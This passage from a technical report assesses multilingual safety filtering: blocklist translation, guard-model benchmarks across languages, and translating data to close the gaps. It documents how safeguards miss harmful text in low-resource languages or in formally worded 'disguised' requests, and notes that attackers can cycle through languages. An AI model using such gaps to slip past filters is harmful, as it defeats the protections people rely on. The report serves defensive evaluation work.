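The translated list works nearly as well in French as the original does in English, but in the average language it misses more than three quarters of toxic comments even under the lenient rule, which requires only one item. English recall is about three times the average under that rule and, as expected from the formula above, the relative gap widens to about six times under the stricter rule, which requires two.

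These figures probably understate how well the lists work, because the translation system may have softened some insults, and a softened comment would count as a miss. The comments were also under 100 words long, which leaves little room for two listed terms, so the two-term rule should cause fewer misses on full web pages.

The worst results came from Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, all languages of India, and the team suspected that its program had split the words wrongly. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, when they applied the lists to translations of 472,991 English sentences. They dropped 27 languages because they couldn't separate the words reliably. These included Thai, Lao and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words, but also Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which do. Those three probably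 failed because common programming tools don't class the vowel signs of their scripts as letters. Such a tool would cut हिन्दी ("Hindi") into three separate consonants, so a filter using it could miss a listed word even if the list was good.

### What native speakers found

The 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues also had native speakers check the flagged sentences in several languages. In Spanish, none of the 1,827 flags was wrong, and in French only one of 898 was. In Western Persian, 35.8% of 1,192 flags were wrong, and in Simplified Chinese, 59.2% of 49 were. These percentages are shares of the flagged sentences, although the researchers call them false-positive rates. The Persian list wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless sentences.

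The good results should also be read with some caution because the sentences came from templates. A single mistranslated word could appear hundreds of times, and the 1,827 correct flags may come from only a few distinct words.

The native speakers also read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language, looking only for inflected forms that the list should have included. They found such forms in 2.9% of the French sentences, 2.5% of the Basque and none of the Spanish, Persian or Simplified Chinese. The researchers took this to mean that the lists missed little.

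For French, that seems too optimistic. The list flagged only 0.19% of all French sentences, but it missed 2.9% of the sampled ones because it lacked the right word forms. The sample came from the kinds of sentence most likely to contain insults, so the miss rate across all French sentences must be lower. But even at a fifteenth of the sampled rate, the list would have missed about as many French sentences for this reason as it caught.

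### Thirty languages compared

Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) report results for each language in *MuTox*. They collected short recordings in 30 languages, asked native-level speakers to label them, and ran the lists on automatic transcripts. This avoids machine-translated test text but adds speech recognition errors.

| Language | Toxic share of test recordings | Precision of the list (share of flags that were right) | Recall of the list |
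|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| German | 24% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Russian | 11% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Turkish | 7% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 12% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Polish | 9% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 12% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Bengali | 3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Urdu | 19% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lists appear to work far better in Finnish and Polish than in English, almost certainly because of how the team chose the recordings. Outside English and Spanish, they used the lists to pick many of the recordings for labelling. More than half of the Polish recordings were included because both the list and a second detector had flagged them, so toxic Polish speech without a listed word was much less likely to enter the test.

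The published recall of 0.88 and precision of 0.12 imply that the list flagged nearly two thirds of the Polish test recordings. Flagging two thirds of them at random would already have given a recall of about 0.67. The precision also means that the speakers rejected about seven of every eight flags.

The zeros are more informative, because selecting recordings with the lists should have raised recall. Poor transcripts are unlikely to explain all of the zeros. On the same kind of transcripts in Hindi, Bengali, Mandarin and Urdu, a trained classifier scored a toxic recording higher than a harmless one 74% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transcripts evidently contained signs of toxicity that the lists did not match. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 21 languages, an earlier version of this classifier had almost 30% better recall than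 the lists at the same precision.

The lists also did much better on profanity, where their recall was above 0.8, than on hate speech and threats, which people can express in ordinary words. A hazard blocklist has the same limitation in every language, since it misses documents that describe a listed substance without naming it.

Hazard terms should be easier to translate than insults, because a technical term usually has one standard equivalent, while an insult depends on slang and culture. Hazard terms also include Latin names and formulas, which need no translation. In languages with little scientific writing, writers may borrow the English term, and then even the untranslated list would catch it. But word endings, compounds and missing spaces affect the matching of chemical terms as much as insults, so the failures in Hindi and Mandarin are more relevant to hazard filters than the average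 recall of 22.8%.

### Improving the lists

Lemmatising can handle inflection by reducing each word to its dictionary form before the comparison, so that "mice" matches "mouse". But it needs a separate tool for each language. Many low-resource languages have none, and a general tool may not cover rare technical words. The translators for *No Language Left Behind* instead wrote out the common forms of each word, which requires no software but makes the lists much longer.

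Languages written without spaces between words are harder to deal with. For Chinese, Burmese and a few others, the NLLB team ran both the list and the text through SentencePiece, a program that learns from data how to split text into pieces. The 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues found that this didn't work well enough to restore the 27 languages they had dropped. The program may split a word differently inside a sentence than on its own, and then the pieces don't match. Searching for the characters without splitting the text is simpler. It produces false matches, but these would matter less if a classifier reviewed them afterwards.

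Native-speaker review is valuable but slow for a list of 6,178 terms. Checking a translation of each term in 20 languages, at an assumed rate of one a minute, would take about 2,000 hours, not counting work on word endings. Reviewers should therefore start with the terms that produce the most hits. Three terms produced nearly all the French hits in the Apertus index, and a Spanish speaker would have noticed immediately that "con" means "with". For low-resource languages, the NLLB team warned that few professional translators are available, so a list may reflect one person's judgement.

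A developer could also build each language's list from documents in that language instead of translating the English one. The frequency check that O'Brien and colleagues used would automatically remove "con" from a Spanish list, because the word is common in all kinds of Spanish text. It would keep local terms that a translator working from English might miss. Finding enough seed documents would be difficult, particularly in languages in which few scientists publish.

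Each list should then run only on text in its own language, while a shared list of identifiers that are the same in every language runs on all text. The shared list would include Latin names, formulas and CAS numbers, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to individual chemicals. Water, for example, is 7732-18-5. These identifiers are precise, but they appear mostly in technical writing, so they would flag many harmless safety sheets and supplier catalogues and miss instructions for amateurs that use only everyday names.

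A keyword list can be combined with other measures. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of web text in 2,282 languages, measured the share of flagged words in each document along with seven other features, such as length, repetition and the share of special characters. It then removed documents whose combination of features was unusual, so a document could be removed even if it contained no listed words. But this method is meant to find spam and damaged text, and a clearly written chemistry manual would not stand out.

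The easiest change to a hazard filter is to have it flag non-English text that contains one listed term instead of requiring two. In the NLLB test, this raised average recall from 3.2% to 22.8% but flagged 2.6% of harmless comments, which a classifier could then clear.

A more thorough change is to skip the blocklist for other languages and send every document in them to the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the computing needed for training when it read only the 8% to 9% of documents that the blocklist passed on. Reading every document would therefore take roughly 10%, and reading only the non-English ones would take about 3% if they made up a third of the corpus. These figures might be too high, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms and so probably made up a disproportionate share of the text the classifier read.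 Many developers could spare that much computing, but it would be worthwhile only if the classifier works in those languages.

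## How much worse do safety classifiers perform outside English?

Published scores by language are scarce for hazard classifiers but plentiful for guard models, which screen the prompts or replies of a deployed chat model. Like hazard classifiers, guard models learn to label text from labelled examples, most of them in English. Their scores are therefore the best available guide to how an English classifier would perform if a developer skipped the blocklist and sent it every Hindi or Zulu document. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies in this section screened training data.

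Most of the studies report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall and usually runs from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two guards can fail in opposite ways and get the same F1 score. Suppose half of the texts in a test are harmful. A guard that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7. A second guard that flags half of the harmful texts and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is also 66.7. If they were used as data filters, the first would delete the whole corpus, while the second would leave half of the hazardous text in place.

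### Ten African languages

Some of the largest losses appear in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Its questions came from a Google project in which 155 professionals from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions on sensitive subjects. One was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

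For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules that a chatbot should follow when answering. Two other language models then wrote pairs of conversations, each conversation three to five turns long. The chatbot follows every rule in one conversation and breaks at least one rule in the other, and the guard has to spot the violations.

Google Translate produced the African versions. The team scored the translations automatically and kept a conversation only if it and its policy both scored above 70%. They chose this cut-off after native speakers of four of the languages each reviewed 20 examples. The filtering left 2,307 test conversations in the ten languages and eliminated an eleventh, Tumbuka.

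The table gives F1 scores when everything is in English, when only the conversation is in an African language, and when both the conversation and the policy are. The second condition resembles using a model to judge non-English documents against an English rubric.

| Model | Type | All English | African conversation, English policy | Both African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard with fixed rules | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
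| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard with fixed rules | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Multilingual guard with fixed rules | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Multilingual guard with fixed rules | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Multilingual guard with fixed rules | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Guard that reads a policy | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard that reads a policy | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
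| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard that reads a policy | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | General language model | 98.04 | 68.72 | 71.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | General language model | 96.17 | 77.32 | 69.68 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General language model | 98.48 | 81.36 | 75.36 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | General language model | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | General language model | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
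| gpt-oss 120B | General language model | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | General language model | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

The average score across all 15 models (not given in the paper) falls from 83.5 in English to 66.7 when the conversations are in African languages, and to 61.7 when the policies are too. The best English score, 98.56 from Qwen 32B, falls to 80.87 and then 73.31. (That score is attributed to the 8B version in the paper's text, but to the 32B version in its table.) The best guard model in English, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, falls from 97.26 to 84.85 and then 78.27.

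English scores are a poor guide to how much performance drops. The seven general models score within five points of one another in English, but range from 68.72 to 87.62 on conversations in African languages. A developer who chose a classifier by its English score could easily pick one of the worst for Yoruba.

The fixed-rule guards scored badly even in English, probably because many of the policies cover matters outside their built-in categories. A guard can score badly by missing violations or by raising false alarms. If about half of the conversations contain violations, as the pairing suggests, NeMoGuard's F1 score of 1.41 means it caught between 0.7% and 1.4% of them, depending on how many false alarms it raised. CultureGuard missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English, so its lower F1 there must come from many more false alarms.

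Error rates also varied a lot between languages. With both parts translated, the models the team examined by language misjudged 44% of the conversations in Nyanja, 42% in Luganda, 32% in Zulu and 24% in Swahili. The Nyanja and Luganda rates are not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 conversations, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

Some of the loss probably comes from the translations rather than the models. If a translated conversation no longer breaks the rule, a guard that lets it through is still scored as missing a violation. The policies were translated less well than the conversations. Before filtering, the Igbo policies had an average quality score of 42.6%, compared with 92.4% for the Igbo conversations. The middle condition, which keeps the policies in English, is therefore a cleaner measure of the effect of changing the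 language.

Abdullahi and colleagues note that none of the models had trained on African-language policy conversations. That need not always hurt performance, since *CREST* (2025) reports that its guard did nearly as well in low-resource languages left out of its training as in those included.

### Missed harm and false alarms

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, most of which have plenty of digital text. GPT-4o translated 1,725 English prompts, each with a chatbot's reply, into the 16 other languages, for a total of 29,325 pairs including the English originals. Each translation keeps the safety label of its English original.

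To check this shortcut, the team asked three people per language to judge a sample of 50 texts. The majority verdicts on the original and the translation agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). But individual judges often disagreed about what counts as harmful, with an agreement of 0.46, so no guard could match all of them on texts like these in any language.

On the harmful prompts in all 17 languages combined, the team's own 7B guard had an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 43.5 for MD Judge. Kumar and colleagues also compared English with other languages on several other benchmarks. The table shows how five of the guards did on three of those benchmarks.

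| Guard | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, other | XSafety, English | XSafety, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 79.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 70.9 | 49.4 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
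| PolyGuard 0.5B | 94.4 | 73.6 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 33.2 |

The size of a guard's language gap depends on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 lost less than two points on MultiJail but 35 on XSafety. Even the larger PolyGuard model, which was trained on 17 languages, lost 37 points on XSafety, so something about that benchmark probably makes the gap look larger than it does on others. Other models produced the labels for MultiJail and XSafety, which could be part of the reason.

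None of these scores separates missed harm from false alarms. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately for 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and two kinds of French. The team drew safety rules from AI regulations in each place and had language models write test requests directly in the local language to avoid translation errors. Five models labelled the requests, and the team kept only those on which at least four agreed.

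Their test has plain requests and disguised ones, which ask for the same kind of thing in professional or bureaucratic language.

| Guard | Plain requests: harmful ones missed | Plain requests: harmless ones flagged | Disguised requests: harmful ones missed | Disguised requests: harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 54% | 46% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
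| PolyGuard 7B | 33% | 22% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56% | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6% | 27% | 28% | 0% |

The smallest Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests about equally often, which is no better than chance. The 8B version rarely flagged harmless requests, but it missed nearly all harmful ones when the wording was formal. The OpenAI guard had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule along with each request.

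These figures pool all languages, including English, so they show how the guards fail but not how much of the failure is due to language. Where separate figures exist, false alarms can be the larger problem. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the smaller of two guards wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi, but missed only 5.8% of harmful Indic prompts.

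A classifier can have a small gap between languages and still miss most unsafe prompts. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 1B caught 45% of unsafe prompts in English and the same share in nine Southeast Asian languages.

### Ranking and thresholds

A guard can do badly in a language because it cannot tell harmful text from harmless text, or because its scores run higher or lower than in English, so the English threshold no longer fits. The second problem takes much less work to fix. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) helps distinguish the two by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100.

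The benchmark covers Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For its general part, speakers of each language corrected machine translations of English prompts and replies, so translation errors should matter less than in *UbuntuGuard*. Scores on these prompts averaged 5.7 points lower than in English. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 93.9 to 90.4, while the smallest PolyGuard model's fell from 91.3 to 75.8. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

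This loss is modest compared with the results for African languages. Part of the difference must come from the languages, since Vietnamese and Indonesian have far more digital text than Ewe or Luganda. But the measure also excludes errors caused only by a badly placed threshold, which F1 includes.

Tasawong and colleagues found that a guard's performance depends heavily on its threshold. Developers usually set it at 0.5, but the F1 scores of two popular guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked at around 0.1. If a guard still scores harmful Thai prompts above safe ones fairly reliably, a developer could recover some of the lost recall by setting a separate threshold for Thai, without retraining the guard. This would require labelled Thai examples, but far fewer than training a new classifier would.

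The benchmark also has prompts about local taboos and misinformation. Scores on these were about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, in English as well as in the local languages. That drop is six times the drop from an unfamiliar language, but the two aren't entirely comparable. Many of the taboo prompts had the label "sensitive", which the team counted as harmless, and a guard of the same quality scores lower on this measure when fewer of the prompts are harmful.

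### When English is the weakest language

Several studies have found that chat models themselves comply with harmful requests more often when the requests are in a low-resource language. A single compliance rate doesn't show why, since the model may be permissive in general or weak in that language, or the translation may have changed the request.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method psychologists developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of exam questions. They gave the 315 MultiJail prompts, in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial chat models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Many configurations are the same model with different settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered every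 prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded them, and on a sample of 300 its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched those of two human graders at least 93% of the time.

The model estimates the probability that a response is safe:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

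| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the chat model behaves in general | Chat model |
| δ | How much safer the chat model is in this language than in English | Chat model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
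| α | How sharply the prompt separates safe chat models from unsafe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0 (all the numbers here are invented). The probability of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the probability drops to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the Swahili wording also hides what makes this prompt dangerous, τ might be 1.5, and the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%.

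The data alone cannot determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most values of τ are close to zero, and used 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language as reference points. The estimates depend partly on these choices, but τ seems to capture a real effect. With it, the model gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without it.

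Unexpectedly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often had their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

The 22 are not independent, because many are variants of the same few models. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was also only about 3%, so large differences between languages were unlikely. But the reversal appeared again in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, this time including eight from GPT. The team also checked whether Grok seemed safe in other languages just because it hadn't understood the request. Only 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

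Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific gap. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found only 40 to be poor or unintelligible, too few to explain much of the variation across the whole set. But poor translations did have larger gaps, with an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the most extreme gaps came from severe mistranslations, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up.

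Classifiers also showed large gaps between English and some accurate translations. Native speakers looked at 30 of these translations and found that 12 contained an idea foreign to the local culture or had lost their threatening tone. The gaps tended to be larger for theft, property crime and weapons than for abstract subjects like discrimination. The weapons result should concern anyone building a hazard filter, but it comes from everyday requests to chatbots rather than technical documents.

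### From guard models to hazard filters

Refusal rates are a poor guide to how well a filter works, because a chat model can recognize a dangerous request and still answer it if its developer trained it to be permissive. A hazard classifier only has to recognize the text. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others too, so their data mostly measure a general readiness to refuse rather than how well a model recognizes any particular subject. The English reversal is therefore no reason to expect an English-trained classifier to do better in Bengali.

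Their method is easier to apply to filters than their results. One could replace the chat models with several filters, the prompts with translated documents, and safe responses with correct flags. A high τ would then indicate documents that the filters flag in English but miss in, say, Korean. Severe mistranslations would distort this test, as they did MultiJail, so native speakers should first check the documents with the most extreme gaps.

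Guard models are a closer comparison because they screen text as a filter does, but many guard benchmarks include prompts written to evade detection, whereas people who write web pages are rarely trying to get past a training-data filter. An attacker can also try one language after another, so a chatbot is only as safe as it is in its weakest language. A filter's developer can instead weight each language by how much text it contributes, so a poor score in Ewe matters less for a corpus with hardly any Ewe in it.

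Hazardous documents are also much rarer in a corpus than harmful prompts are in these benchmarks, so an F1 score from a balanced test doesn't apply to filtering. Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If half of the texts are harmful, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 92. If one in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is under 2% and its F1 is below 4. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful figures in guard studies because they don't depend on how common hazardous text is. A false-positive rate like the 68.5% for Indic prompts would annoy chatbot users, but a filter with that rate would delete most of the Hindi in the corpus.

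Misses should be less common and false alarms more common on web documents, which can run to many pages, than on guard prompts, which are usually short. This is because the filter of O'Brien and colleagues removes a whole document if any one chunk scores above the threshold. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks in English and 5% in Hindi, and its errors are independent. It would remove 10% of harmless ten-chunk documents in English and 40% in Hindi. But a classifier that recognizes only half of the hazardous chunks in Hindi would still catch 88% of documents that contain three of them.

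The subject matter probably gives hazard filters an advantage over guard models in other languages. Many guard benchmarks test judgements about whether a reply offends local norms or a user means harm, which vary between cultures. Judgements about whether a paper contains technical knowledge of pathogens vary much less, and the paper's Latin names and gene symbols give a classifier familiar terms to recognize in any language. *BabelSafe* gives a reason for caution, because guards trained on openly harmful requests missed most of its formally worded disguised requests, and technical papers are also formal. The classifier of O'Brien and colleagues was trained on such papers, so it should cope better with that style, but it might have more trouble with a casual forum post in Russian.

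The small size of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, however, suggests a larger gap, because smaller guards lost more outside English. On MultiJail, PolyGuard lost 21 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 7.5 with 7 billion. On the general Southeast Asian prompts, Llama Guard 3 lost 8.5 points with 1 billion parameters and 3.5 with 8 billion. The classifier's encoder, ModernBERT-Large, has about 0.4 billion parameters, and its further training was only in English, whereas both PolyGuard models were trained on many languages. The losses of the smallest guards are therefore a better starting point for estimating the classifier's coverage gap than the average over all guards.

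## Does translating the English training examples close the gap?

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 English documents. A developer who wanted it to work in Russian could translate those documents and train it on the Russian versions as well. The developer could instead leave the classifier unchanged and translate every Russian document in the corpus into English before filtering.

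Researchers have tried both routes on guard models and on classifiers for insults and hate speech. None of the studies in this section tested a filter on training data, so the evidence is indirect.

### What each route costs and repairs

Translating the training examples is far cheaper. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) estimated in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* that GPT-5-mini could translate 2,113 English test items into 11 languages for about $97, or 0.4 cents per translation. At that price, translating 198,184 documents into 17 languages would cost about $14,000.

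The other route is to translate the corpus into English. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) gives document counts for 17 languages in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text. The counts total 2.46 billion documents, and translating them all would cost about $10 million. Both cost estimates are too low, because papers and web pages are longer than most test items. A small open-weight translation model would be cheaper, but the corpus would still require about 700 times as many translations as the training examples. A developer could save money by translating only a sample of the corpus, scoring it with the English filter and training a multilingual classifier on the scores. The next section covers this approach.

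Translating the documents themselves fixes more of the filter, however. Once a Russian document is in English, the English blocklist can match its terms, and the classifier can process it without retraining. Translated training examples help only the classifier. A Russian document would still need to contain two blocklisted terms to reach the classifier, so the developer would also have to translate the blocklist or skip it for other languages. The classifier would also need an encoder that can process Russian.

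### Translating documents into English

*Translate, then Detect*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, tests the second route on texts that people wrote and labelled in 17 languages. Each pipeline's score is the chance that it rates a toxic text higher than a harmless one. In 13 of 16 languages, translating the text into English before classifying it beat using an off-the-shelf classifier on the original. Translation did less well against classifiers trained on the same kind of text in the same language, winning in only three of seven languages, but few languages have such a classifier.

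The comparison uses the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which favors the translation route because it had more combinations to choose from. When both routes used the same classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems. It therefore helps least in languages like Amharic, which has 280,355 documents in FineWeb2 compared with 605 million for Russian. A developer may be able to accept this, since more hazardous text probably gets past the filter in languages with more web text.

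Average scores can also hide mistakes about individual documents. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared judgements of chatbot replies in the original language with judgements of the same replies translated into English. The averages moved by at most 0.07, and by almost nothing overall, but the correlation between individual judgements was only about 0.8. Errors that cancel out don't affect a benchmark average, but a filter decides on one document at a time, so deleting a harmless page doesn't make up for letting a hazardous one through.

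### Training on translated examples

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA turned an English safety dataset into training data in eight more languages. A language model first picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and a second rewrote them in English for the target culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals. Four models then labelled the rewritten examples, and the team kept those whose majority label still matched the original. The team used Google Translate to translate everything into the target language.

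In the last step, the team translated each example back into English and had an English guard model label both the original and the returned version as safe or unsafe. They dropped the example if the labels differed. They cared more about preserving the label than the exact meaning, because a slightly mistranslated threat is still a useful example of a threat. The team also had a model score the translations and discarded the worst ones.

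The table shows F1 scores on the team's own test prompts for three guards built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | English | German | Arabic | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 86.3 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| With translations | 86.6 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| With translations and cultural adaptation | 86.8 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 84.8 |

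Plain translation cut the gap between English and Japanese from 36 points to about one. It raised the average score across all the benchmarks used from 64.2 to 81.7, and cultural adaptation added another 1.1 points. But the test prompts in the table came from the same pipeline as the training data, which gives an advantage to a guard trained on that pipeline's translations.

Better evidence comes from Aya Red-teaming, a separate collection of harmful prompts annotated by people. The English-only guard caught 28% of the Arabic prompts, while the one trained on plain translations caught 86%. The collection seems to contain only harmful prompts, though, so these results don't show how often either guard flags harmless ones.

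The large gap that remains on XSafety probably comes from its labels. The finished guard caught 81% of harmful prompts in English but only 47% to 50% in the six other languages. The published recall and F1 scores imply a precision of 72% in English and 100% in the other languages, which is plausible only if every prompt outside English is labelled harmful. If 44% of the English prompts are labelled harmful and the guard flags the same prompts in every language, its recall would be 81% in English and about 50% elsewhere, without any real gap. The labels may also explain part of the large XSafety losses in the previous section.

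A developer may not need translations in every language. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of the guard on between two and twelve languages and tested each on 17. The average F1 on their own prompts was 79.1 with two training languages (English and Hindi), 84.3 with four (adding Arabic and Japanese) and 85.3 with twelve. Each average includes languages the guard wasn't trained on. But adding training data for eight more of the test languages raised the average by only one point, so the guard trained on four languages seems to do nearly as well without those translations.

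None of the 17 languages is low-resource, and CultureGuard did much worse in the African languages that Abdullahi and colleagues tested, mostly because of false alarms.

### When the script gives the answer away

An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, a pair of small guards that the company Astroware AI released in July 2026, also raised false alarms. Its developers had translated only the harmful training examples. A classifier trained on such data can label every Chinese example correctly just by recognizing Chinese characters, without learning anything about the content. The early version rated harmless sentences as almost certainly unsafe, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

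A hazard filter with this fault would have excellent recall in Chinese but would also delete most of the Chinese web. A test containing only hazardous documents would not reveal the problem.

The remedy is to include harmless examples in every language. If harmful and harmless texts occur in the same proportions in Chinese as in English, the language no longer helps the classifier guess the label. The harmless texts should also cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, or the classifier will learn to react to certain words. Astroware's developers therefore wrote their English examples in pairs that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as a request for help with a weapon and a question about the treaty that bans it. They translated both halves of each pair into 46 languages. Doing the same for O'Brien and colleagues' filter would mean translating the general biology papers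 as well as the papers containing proxy knowledge.

The table shows the developers' own results, together with the share of harmful examples in each group's training data.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harm missed, 0.8B guard | False alarms, 0.8B guard | Harm missed, 4B guard | False alarms, 4B guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
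| European and Hebrew | 26.7% | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

The developers describe this as an internal test, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, the translated benchmark of Kumar and colleagues. But the published averages fit the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts almost exactly, and the overall F1 scores are identical. If the two tests are the same, the "Indic" row covers only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" row covers only Thai.

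The coverage gap is small compared with those in the previous section, at most 8.4 points for the smaller guard. The false alarms in the Indic and Southeast Asian rows are harder to explain. A general tendency to flag non-Latin scripts can't fully explain them, because Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts caused about as many false alarms as English ones. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups, but their table shows even smaller shares for the European languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which did much better. A badly placed threshold could cause some of the false alarms, but nobody outside the company can tell, because the developers don't publish how well the guards rank prompts in each language.

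The training data also included seven African languages that are not in the table. In the languages with the least data, the developers planned to hold back up to 70% of the examples for testing, compared with 10% in the largest languages. This allows a more thorough test where the guard is most likely to fail, but leaves less training data for those languages. The developers also kept every translation of an example, and its harmless twin, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Anyone testing a hazard filter on translated documents should do the same, because otherwise the filter may have been trained on a translation of a test document.

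### Translators that refuse

Many language models refuse to translate dangerous text, which can cause errors whether a developer is translating the training examples or the corpus. When translating training examples, the developer can end up with a refusal in the dataset under the label of the text it replaced. When the corpus is translated, the filter receives an English refusal, classifies it as harmless and keeps the original document. But a refusal also suggests that the original may be hazardous, so a pipeline that recognizes refusals could send those documents for closer inspection.

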